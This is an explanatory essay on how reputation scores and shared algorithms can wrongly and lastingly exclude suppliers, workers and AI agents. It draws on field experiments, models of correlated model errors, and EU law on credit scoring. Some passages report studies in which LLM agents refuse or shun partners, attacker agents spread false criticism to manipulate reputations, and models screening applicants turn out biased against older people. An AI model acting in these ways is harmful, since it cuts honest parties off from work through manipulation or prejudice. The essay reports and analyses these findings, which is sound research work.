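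Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, or on a cold one either. People and organisations learn in the same way when they repeat what worked and drop what didn't. Denrell and March argued that this could explain some behaviour that others attribute to a fear of risk.

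A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A purchasing agent's log has the same gap. If every supplier the agent hires performs well, its principal will probably conclude that the reputation threshold works, even if the agent has turned away others who were just as good.

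### A model with three trial jobs

Suppose buyers give every new translation agent three trial jobs, then hire it only while its Beta score, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is at least 0.7, where *s* is the number of successes in *n* jobs. An agent that does all three jobs well scores 4/5, or 0.8, and keeps getting work. If it fails one of the three, it scores 3/5, or 0.6, and buyers drop it. They also drop it if its first failure comes on the fourth job, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. If the first failure comes on the fifth job, the score is 5/7, or 0.71, and buyers keep hiring it. An agent that fails once in its first four jobs is therefore never hired again.

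An agent that does 90% of its jobs well is comfortably above the buyers' standard. But its chance of doing the first four jobs well is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, so buyers drop it by job four 34.4% of the time. Nearly all the risk is in those first four jobs, and only about one in twenty of the agents that get through them later falls below the threshold.

The excluded agents are close to getting back in. An agent that did two of its three jobs well needs two more good jobs to reach 0.71, and it has an 81% chance of doing both well. But nobody hires it, so its score stays at 0.6.

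Buyers are much better at correcting the opposite error, keeping a bad agent. Of 1,000 agents that do 60% of their jobs well, about 130 get through the first four jobs by luck, but only about 26 are still working after 20. Of 1,000 agents that do 90% of their jobs well, buyers drop 344 within the first four jobs, and none of those returns.

Bias in the ratings makes this worse. Suppose some customers mark good jobs as bad, so that an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a recorded rate of 85%. Its chance of exclusion by job four rises by 13 points, from 34.4% (1 − 0.9⁴) to 47.8% (1 − 0.85⁴).

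As the table shows, longer trials and lower thresholds both greatly reduce how often buyers would drop the 90% agent within its first 20 jobs.

| Rule | Accurate ratings | Ratings that record 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trial jobs, threshold 0.7 | 37.6% | 54.3% |
| 3 trial jobs, threshold 0.6 | 8.7% | 18.5% |
| 10 trial jobs, threshold 0.7 | 9.9% | 25.1% |
| 10 trial jobs, threshold 0.6 | 1.4% | 5.7% |

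Either change has a downside for buyers. An agent that fails half the time would spoil an average of five orders in a ten-job trial. In a three-job trial, the same agent would pass one time in eight with a threshold of 0.7, and half the time with a threshold of 0.6. Stricter buyers exclude far more good agents. At a threshold of 0.8, a single failure in the first seven jobs excludes an agent, and this would happen to more than half of the agents that succeed 90% of the time.

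Biased ratings remain unfair even under gentler rules. Under the gentlest rule in the table, few good agents lose their work, but those with biased records are four times as likely to lose it as those with accurate records.

The model assumes harsh conditions, in which every buyer uses the same score and threshold and none ever deals with an agent below it. Real markets are messier, so it is worth checking how much of this exclusion happens in them.

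### Freelancers who needed a first rating

The model assumes that somebody offers the trial jobs, but these were hard to get on oDesk. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) describes an experiment there with 3,767 data-entry workers who had applied for a job at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random to spend up to ten hours typing census records into a spreadsheet, then publicly rated their work from one to five, based on measures such as speed and accuracy. About three-quarters of those hired had never had a job on the site.

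Over the next two months, 12% of the inexperienced workers in the control group found a job on oDesk, and average earnings in the group were about $10. Among the inexperienced workers whom Pallais had hired and given an ordinary rating with a bland comment, 30% found another job, and average earnings were $27.

The rating, rather than the job itself, seems to have helped these workers get hired again. For nine to 11 days, other employers could see that somebody had hired them but not how well they had done. While they were working for Pallais, they were no more likely than the control group to get other jobs. In the week after the ratings appeared, they got significantly more jobs than the control group. Ten hours of typing is also unlikely to have taught them much.

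Employers have little reason to do this themselves, because trying out a novice takes time and money, and once the rating is public, most of the benefit goes to the worker. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 per hire, and 30% of the workers who sent back the data got more than a third of the cells wrong. Still, a job with her raised a worker's earnings elsewhere on the site by an average of about $20 in two months and $66 in six, so the trials created more value than any one employer could have captured.

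This supports the half of the trap in which capable people stay out of work because nobody has evidence about them. It is less informative about false bad ratings, because Pallais based her ratings on actual performance. Workers who got one or two stars earned $23 less than the control group, but they might have done badly anyway.

Another part of the experiment does isolate the effect of bad news. Pallais randomly chose some workers with at least four stars to receive a detailed comment. Workers whose comment revealed that they had missed the deadline earned $35 less over two months than similar workers whose comments didn't mention it. That is a large loss, since workers with four or five stars and a bland comment earned $54 on average. Few workers had missed the deadline, so the $35 figure is uncertain. Revealing slow or inaccurate typing had no clear effect, possibly because employers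 had to click to see that part of the comment.

### After the first complaint on eBay

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) reports that eBay sellers' sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week after their first negative rating. At that rate, sales would halve in about eight weeks. The next negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and just before quitting they received more negative ratings than usual.

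This looks like the trap, but there are other explanations. A seller whose service gets worse will collect complaints and lose customers even if nobody reads the ratings. A seller who has already decided to quit may stop packing things carefully. To isolate the effect of the rating itself, researchers need ratings that are unrelated to the seller's conduct.

In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) found evidence that one negative rating makes further negative ratings more likely. They used negative ratings that eBay buyers gave by accident and later withdrew. They looked at sales made before the accidental rating but rated after it, so the seller could not have reacted by changing the service. These sales were about one percentage point more likely to get a negative rating, which is a big increase on a site where only about 2.6% of ratings were negative or neutral.

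The effect was much larger for sellers with short records, at about four percentage points for those with up to 73 positive ratings and 0.6 points for those with more. Hui, Klein and Stahl think a negative rating makes buyers less sure about a seller, so a buyer who then has a bad experience learns more from it and is more willing to report it. The additional complaints may therefore be honest ones that buyers would otherwise have kept to themselves.

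A false mark can therefore lead to true ones, and an honest seller with a few ordinary failures may end up with a worse record than a rival with just as many failures. The study doesn't show whether these sellers recovered after eBay removed the accidental ratings.

### One false vote

Sometimes other people correct a false mark. *Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, describes a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. The researchers secretly added false votes to comments. According to MIT News, a false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25%. False down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers joined in with the criticism while others voted the comment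 up to correct it, and these effects cancelled out.

This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because the false praise lasted and the false criticism faded. But voting is very different from hiring, because a reader can correct an unfair down-vote in a second without risking anything, while a buyer who suspects that a seller's rating is unfair has to risk an order to find out. The false praise was also never tested, whereas a missed delivery can expose an overrated seller.

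Readers also need to see a comment before they can correct its score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, which shows high-scoring items first, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time alone. One false down-vote lowered a post's final score by an average of 5% and a comment's by 37%. Popular posts get thousands of comments, and Reddit displays only the top 200 by default, so few readers may see a comment that starts badly.

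Ranking by score is a plausible reason for the different results, but neither experiment isolated it. Friendship may also have mattered. Reddit users are mostly strangers, while on the other site, the network researcher Duncan Watts told MIT News, friends had corrected negative votes. A few hugely popular comments strongly affect Reddit's averages, so the 37% figure is less certain than the finding that down-votes did some lasting harm.

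### Twenty-five transactions

Some of the most encouraging evidence about ratings also comes from Hui, Klein and Stahl, who studied how many sales it takes before buyers can tell good sellers from worse ones. In a survey, 1,000 American online shoppers estimated that 69% of new eBay sellers were high-quality, and that a high-quality seller gives a good experience 88% of the time and a "not-so-good" seller 49% of the time. The researchers put these numbers into a model of when buyers leave ratings, fitted the rest of the model to eBay's records, and simulated 10,000 sellers.

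At the start, the simulated buyers' best guess was that every seller was high-quality, which was right 69% of the time. After 25 transactions, which produced about 17 ratings on average, they could classify sellers correctly 95% of the time, even though unhappy buyers were much less likely to leave a rating. Buyers who know about such a bias can allow for it, for example by treating a missing rating as a mildly bad sign.

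If this is right, a single unlucky rating shouldn't matter for long. In the translation example, a trial of 25 jobs would wrongly exclude an agent that succeeds on 90% of jobs only about 0.2% of the time.

But every simulated seller keeps trading, however bad its record. Under the rule with three trial jobs and a threshold of 0.7, buyers would drop one of these high-quality sellers by the fourth sale 39% of the time, long before the ratings became reliable. The simulation is consistent with the exclusion model because it shows how quickly buyers would learn if they kept buying.

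Many real sellers never get that far. The 141,138 sellers who started on eBay in March 2011 averaged 24 transactions in their first year, but the busiest 5% made about two-thirds of the sales. The others averaged about eight each. Some of them surely only wanted to sell a few things, but a seller with eight sales has at most eight ratings.

In the simulation, buyers can also see every unrated sale. ERC-8004 doesn't give customers that information, because it records ratings but not jobs. An agent with one complaint from 500 jobs can therefore look the same as one with a complaint from its only job.

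### When Airbnb paid for reviews

Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, found no benefit to hosts when Airbnb paid guests to leave reviews, though such payments should help newcomers if they suffer from a lack of ratings. The trial ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 homes that had been booked but had no reviews. If a guest hadn't left a review about eight days after checking out, Airbnb sent a reminder, which for a random half of the homes also offered a $25 coupon for leaving one.

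The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%, and lowered the average rating slightly, from 4.48 stars to 4.41. Homes in the coupon group got slightly more bookings, but for shorter stays, and they did not sell more nights or earn detectably more money. Matches between guests and homes may have become worse, since guests who stayed in these homes went on to use Airbnb less. Fradkin and Holtz think this is partly because the paid reviews were a poorer guide to quality than voluntary ones.

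They give several reasons why the extra reviews achieved so little. These homes were already getting guests, so other reviews soon arrived anyway. A home can also take only one booking per night, which limits how much a good review can add. And Airbnb displayed a home's star rating only once it had three ratings, then rounded the average to the nearest half star, so one extra rating rarely changed what guests saw.

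Pallais found something similar among workers who already had experience on oDesk. More than half of those in the control group found work within two months, and an additional job with an ordinary rating and comment didn't help those outside the control group. A rating matters most to people who can't get work without it. But Airbnb's trial left out every home that nobody had booked, and Fradkin and Holtz acknowledge that their results don't apply to such homes.

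Airbnb's hiding of the stars until the third rating may help newcomers more than the coupons did. It keeps an unlucky first star rating from scaring off the next guest, although guests could still read the review. But it only works if people will book a home without a star rating, and a routing agent with a minimum score might treat a missing score as a failing one.

### When exclusion lasts

Whether an error corrects itself depends largely on how strongly buyers react to it. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, studied choices between a better option and a worse one that had become popular by accident. Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse option on its merits, but 95% of the first customers happened to pick it. If later customers give equal weight to their own judgement and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose it. If its overall share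 then falls to, say, 75%, only 45% of the next group will choose it, and the better option eventually becomes more popular. The worse option keeps its lead only if its popularity attracts at least as large a share of new customers as it had before.

Van de Rijt re-analysed six earlier experiments and found that the better option was gaining ground in all of them. In a new, longer experiment, it won every time. But people in these experiments could always see and choose the unpopular option. When buyers require a minimum score, a supplier just below it gets no orders, however good it is, so its share can't grow. Even without a minimum, AI agents may react too strongly to ratings for errors to correct themselves. One of the shopping models that Cherep and colleagues tested followed a small difference in ratings far more closely than people did.

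Occasional orders help an agent recover, but slowly. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the hot stove effect to cases in which learners choose a disappointing option less often rather than never. The bias against such options remains. Suppose buyers send the translation agent that scored 0.6 one job for every 20 they send to each rival. The agent needs two good jobs to recover, and a rival will do 40 in that time. A large company can wait that long more easily than a freelancer can.

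Excluded parties can also get work when the favourites are too busy. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which AI agents chose the carriers. New carriers were not shut out for good, because established ones turned down some loads and the newcomers got a trial carrying them. The same can happen with plumbers or holiday homes. It is less likely with software, because the operator of a popular translation agent can usually run more copies of it. Markets in which AI agents hire each other may therefore offer fewer accidental second chances than markets in which they hire people.

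Letting old ratings fade doesn't by itself end an agent's exclusion. In Jøsang and Ismail's version of the Beta score, old ratings fade only when new ones arrive. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), AI agents that negotiate with each other keep Beta scores in which old evidence fades after every episode, even if nothing new has happened. Good ratings fade along with bad ones, so the translation agent's score would gradually fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the score of an agent with no record. Fading can bring the agent back only if buyers then offer it trial jobs, as they would a newcomer.

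Many agents may never get new ratings. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation system based on payment records, in which a newly listed provider stays unrated until at least one customer from a buyer's network of "co-users" has hired it. On ERC-8004, a buyer that required a Beta score of 0.7 and offered no trials would exclude every agent with only one rating, even a perfect one.

Trials should at least be cheaper with AI agents than they were for Pallais. A buyer could give an unknown translation agent a page it already has a good translation of, and check the result in seconds. The agent's operator could also offer the first few jobs free, or even pay the buyer to try the agent. Pallais's model implies that employers would try more novices if novices could pay them to, which oDesk did not allow. But a routing agent that filters by score before it compares prices would never consider the offer.

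## How exclusion spreads between platforms and agents

A good supplier that one buyer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this helps less if the next buyer is likely to make the same mistake. Suppose five routing agents each wrongly reject 10% of good suppliers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good supplier is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same score and threshold, they reject the same 10% of good suppliers, leaving those suppliers with no other agent to try.

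Even a modest overlap in agents' errors makes it much more likely that they all reject the same good supplier. Suppose a tenth of good suppliers have something in their records that agents tend to misread, such as a burst of ratings on a single day. Each agent rejects half of these suppliers and about 5.6% of the other good ones, so it still rejects 10% overall. The chance that all five agents reject a given good supplier is then one in 320.

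Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two decision-makers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. In the example, ρ is about 0.2, and any two agents both reject 2.8% of good suppliers instead of 1%.

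### One record, many readers

The best field evidence on shared scoring comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them if the person applied for another position within 330 days. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, so an applicant who failed one of these models at one company would also fail it at the others.

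The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each application had independently faced that chance of rejection, about 0.02% of people who applied to ten positions would have been rejected from all ten, but 4% were. Some of this gap may simply reflect who keeps applying, since people who find a job stop and weaker candidates continue.

To get around this, the researchers ran the stored game results through every model and found that each applicant would have passed at least one. But applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions for fewer than 0.1% of them to fail everywhere, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

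Bommasani and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of rejections closely matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently, although the invented applicants may have been more alike than real ones. Neither dataset shows how many rejections were wrong, because the researchers did not test whether the games predict how well people do their jobs.

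Shared records also cause problems when a correction doesn't reach every copy. The customer who complained about the packaging firm's lost parcel might revoke the rating, but a purchasing agent that saved "unreliable supplier" in its memory may never check the rating again.

Copies of a complaint can also be counted as new evidence. If two monitoring services read the complaint and each posted its own bad rating, the firm would have nine good ratings out of 13, or 69%. It would then need 14 good orders in a row to get back to 85%, instead of the three it would need without the copies. If the customer revoked the original complaint, the score would rise only to 75%.

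Agent registries currently share very little. ERC-8004 keeps separate ratings on each blockchain, and Xiong and colleagues found that only 629 of 173,473 agents declared registrations on more than one. The correlation between an agent's two scores was 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base, though the latter could easily be chance.

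A bad score on one chain therefore barely predicts an agent's score on another. This limits the damage from a false rating, but it also suggests that the scores are not very useful, since a reliable agent should do well on both chains. Xiong and colleagues want better protection against fake ratings and a way to verify that two registrations belong to the same agent before anyone makes scores portable. Otherwise, manipulation on the weakest chain would spread to the rest.

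### Different models, same mistakes

Buyers with separate records can still reject the same suppliers if their agents run on the same model, or on models that produce similar judgments. Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of farming a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods its users had before.

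In their model, two firms take turns hiring. If both use an algorithm that underrates the best candidate, both miss that person, whereas with separate methods the second firm could catch the first one's mistake. Yet each firm may do better with the more accurate shared algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to give it up.

Sharing only some components can have a similar effect. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and others, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Results were mixed for systems adapted from the same large pre-trained model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

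Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but still make them about the same parties.

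Some 2026 studies found even more overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

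However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, and an excluded supplier needs only one buyer to judge it correctly. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, warns against using correlations between pairs of models to estimate how often all of them fail. On open-ended tasks, the chance that every model failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what those correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model almost always had the right answer.

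Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families prevents shared errors. With detectors that read the models' internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of detector, that share rose slightly.

The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If two agents each wrongly reject 10% of good suppliers, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both reject from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each agent's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces the share to 2.0%.

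Similar overlap appears when models screen job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants presumably deserved to be rejected, and accurate models should agree about them.

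In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) show how hard it is to separate good judgement from shared prejudice. They had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of applicants that every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Post-training made the models better at recognising relevant skills, but it also biased eight of the ten against older applicants. Across groups defined by race, gender and age, the share with no callbacks ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

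None of these studies gave the models reputation scores. The shopping experiments suggest that agents will disagree about some things, such as the best position on a page, but share other preferences, such as for higher ratings and AI-written descriptions. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents on different models wrongly refuse the same supplier.

Errors shared between models can also produce many bad ratings at once. If ten purchasing agents run on the same model and it misreads a delivery date, the supplier gets ten complaints about one misunderstanding. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine agents' answers that caps the total weight of agents built on the same model. An aggregator could do the same with ratings if it knew which model each rater used. Since different models share many errors too, this would remove only part of the problem.

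### Losing standing through others

Some algorithms pass reputation along a network, so an agent can lose standing without anyone complaining about it. As well as passing on credit from an agent's users, Seliuchenko's TrustFlow can add negative links, which are flags for spam, harmful behaviour or poor quality. Leaving aside topics and outside sources of reputation, an agent's score becomes

α × (credit from users − β × penalties from flags) + (1 − α) × starting score

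with α set to 0.85 and β to 0.15. Credit and penalties both depend on the standing of the agent they come from. In a test, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60–66% and did not change the ranks of legitimate agents. The two were a pair of fake identities, so presumably few honest agents relied on them for credit.

A false flag against a busy, honest agent could do more harm to other agents. If the flagged agent lost 60% of its reputation, the credit it passed to its suppliers would fall by 60%. A small supplier that got nearly all its credit from this customer would lose almost as much, while a supplier with ten equally important customers would lose about 6%. The flagged agent's complaints would also count for less, making it harder for that agent to report a real cheat. TrustFlow gives flags backed by a cryptographically signed response six times the weight of other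 flags, which should at least make invented complaints less effective.

An agent can also lose standing by *refusing* a party with a bad reputation. Biologists and game theorists have studied this problem in the theory of indirect reciprocity, which tries to explain why people help strangers who will never repay them. In the standard model, a donor can give up something small to provide a larger benefit to someone else. The donor gains overall if helping earns them a good reputation and others then help them.

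The simplest rule is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. A person's score rises when they help and falls when they refuse, no matter who asked. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains why this breaks down when people make mistakes. Suppose Ana tries to help someone but her payment fails, so her score falls. Ben refuses to help Ana because of her bad score, and his score falls too. Cleo then refuses Ben, so one failed payment has started a chain of refusals among people who were all willing to cooperate.

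A rule called standing fixes this by treating some refusals as justified. Ben keeps his good reputation because Ana's was bad when he refused her, so Cleo has no reason to refuse him. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that take the recipient's reputation into account and can sustain cooperation despite errors. Some rules that consider the recipient's reputation also punish people for helping someone with a bad one. Under such a rule, anyone who gives Ana a second chance risks their own reputation.

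ERC-8004's plain average is closer to image scoring. If a supplier refuses a badly rated buyer, the buyer's agent can give the supplier a bad rating, which counts toward the average regardless of why the supplier refused. Whoever requests the score could count only raters in good standing, which is closer to the standing rule. But then a buyer with an undeserved bad score would lose suppliers and also have its ratings ignored.

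The leading eight also assume that everyone agrees on who is good. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated people forming their own opinions from private, noisy and incomplete information. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains how a single disagreement can lead to more, because people who disagree about one person also judge that person's later dealings differently.

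Suppose Ana helps Ben, but Cleo mistakenly thinks she refused, so Cleo considers Ana bad and turns her away. Everyone else still thinks well of Ana, so they see Cleo refuse a good person for no reason and think less of Cleo. Because of one small misunderstanding, Ana has lost one partner and Cleo has lost several. In simulations with private information, the leading eight rules for judging reputation no longer work reliably. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* examines graded reputations rather than just good or bad ones, and finds that the rules differ in how quickly they recover from one disagreement.

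A public score would prevent this quarrel, because everyone would see the same record of Ana. But if Cleo's mistaken report went into that record, Ana could lose everyone's help instead of only Cleo's.

### When AI agents gossip

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, using a system called RepuNet with 20 AI agents. They prompted some agents to be selfish and others to be altruistic. The agents played three games in which selfishness benefits the individual in the short run but leaves the group worse off. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about its partner to a third agent.

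The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference, but gossip added little once agents had reputations. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, whereas people pass on complaints more readily than praise. Agents with low reputations ended up isolated. They had generally cooperated less, but Ren and colleagues did not measure how many cooperative agents were wrongly shunned.

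In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with a system called ALIGN. Every agent was told to pursue its own long-term gain, and no two agents met more than once in the main game, so none could repay a favour directly. After each turn, the agent that had asked for help broadcast gossip about the donor in one of five tones, from approving to critical. Agents running on six of the eight models never helped anyone without gossip, but with it they helped between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

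In the runs with the 100% result, which used a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, no agent refused another, so no cooperative agent was shunned. At the other end of the range, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 40% of the time. Some of those refusals may have been of agents that had always helped, but the main results don't count those separately.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that praised each other, spread false criticism of everyone else and never helped. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers, partly because they checked gossip against their own experience. But an honest agent could have lost most of its partners without this showing in the average. The researchers warn that real systems of this kind could "unfairly ostracize individuals" without safeguards.

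When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 without telling agents what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. ERC-8004 has a similar weakness, since its raters use different scales under the same tag. Reasoning models were also more likely than ordinary chat models to criticise an agent that refused to help, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. RepuNet's positive gossip, which came from GPT-4o mini, may therefore be a poor guide to how newer agents will talk about each other.

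### Is being shut out everywhere a separate wrong?

A supplier loses an order each time it is wrongly rejected. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a system that shuts the same people out everywhere raises a moral problem beyond the harm of each rejection. Someone rejected by one employer's algorithm may be accepted by another's, but if all employers use the same algorithm, its quirks can shut that person out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman think this is wrong even if the excluded people don't belong to any disadvantaged group. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) set out this argument and try to rebut it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*.

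*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) makes a related case in terms of bottlenecks, points that people have to pass through to reach many opportunities. In later work, Creel argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. They accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, more people would be hired with separate algorithms, but say this assumes there are more jobs to fill.

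This reply is much weaker for AI agents. An office worker who takes one job leaves the others for the runners-up, but a popular translation agent that runs in many copies can take all 100 orders, so fewer suppliers get work even though the number of orders stays the same. A fixed threshold also stops buyers from moving down the list. The reply works better for the packaging firm, whose competitors can handle only a limited number of orders.

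Shared algorithms have some advantages for the people they judge. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, and applying widely mattered less. Applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms used the same model. Separate algorithms therefore favour people with the time to keep trying. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and fix when it comes from one algorithm.

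They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance, since some candidates are better qualified than others. That is a reasonable answer to a supplier that rarely delivers, but not to one that meets the buyers' standard and gets no orders because of a false rating, since that supplier's complaint is that buyers ignored its merit.

The best argument that total exclusion is worse than several separate rejections is that it cuts off the evidence needed to correct the mistake. As long as one of five purchasing agents still buys from the packaging firm, the firm can earn good ratings that the others will see. Hedden and Raghavan take a version of this argument more seriously, because a single algorithm tends to stick with candidates it already knows. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether that is practical. Combining today's language models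 would probably preserve many of the errors they share.

Creel's preferred remedy is to add some randomness to each firm's decisions. Suppose five purchasing agents share a score that wrongly excludes 10% of good suppliers, and each agent independently ignores the threshold for one supplier in ten, chosen at random. A wrongly excluded supplier would then have a 41% chance of being accepted by at least one agent, and the share of good suppliers with no buyers would fall from 10% to 5.9%. Each agent would also accept a tenth of the suppliers it would have been right to reject, so it would make sense to keep first orders from suppliers accepted this way small.

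## What rated parties can learn about their scores

The owner of the packaging firm noticed only that orders fell. To do anything about it, the owner would need to know that a reputation score exists, what data it uses, how the formula weighs them, and that the score was the reason buyers stayed away. A public registry such as ERC-8004 provides only part of this information.

| What the firm wants to know | Who knows | What ERC-8004 reveals |
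|---|---|---|
| Does anyone keep a score on it? | Aggregators | The ratings, but not the scores that aggregators make from them |
| What data feed the score? | The aggregator | All the ratings, but not which of them counted, or any data from elsewhere |
| How does the formula weigh them? | The aggregator or the buyer | Nothing |
| Did the score cause a refusal? | The buyer's routing agent, if it keeps a log | Nothing |

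The last gap, and the hardest to close, is that a supplier may not know it was excluded. A purchasing agent that filters out a supplier never contacts it, whereas a bank that turns down a loan has to notify the applicant. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) warns that when a system works in the background like this, people may be unable to tell whether technology affected them.

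A firm can't easily detect refusals from its sales figures. Suppose it averages ten enquiries a month, arriving at random, and then half of its customers' agents start to filter it out. It would now expect five a month, but even without the filtering, about one month in 15 would bring five or fewer. A total of ten over two months would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, but the owner still couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad score or a cheaper competitor.

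The owner could also run a purchasing agent, ask it for boxes and see whether it suggests the firm. That might reveal a problem with a popular model or aggregator, but not a threshold that one buyer has set privately.

### When a score counts as a decision

European law gives people some rights to information about their scores, and the leading cases are about credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

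*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, is a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

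Under this argument, OQ could not have required anyone to explain the score. SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score but would not have owed an explanation, and the lender, which made the decision, generally doesn't know. The CJEU prevented this outcome by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

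The ruling did not give OQ the factors or weights. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in her case, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it. SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

An aggregator whose scores determine who gets work looks a lot like SCHUFA. But whether its score counts as a decision depends on how buyers use it, which the aggregator may not know. AI models differ so much in how strongly they react to ratings that the same score could be a decision when one model uses it and only background information when another does. And if a buyer calculates its own average directly from ERC-8004, the rated party has no aggregator to ask.

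### An explanation that didn't match the score

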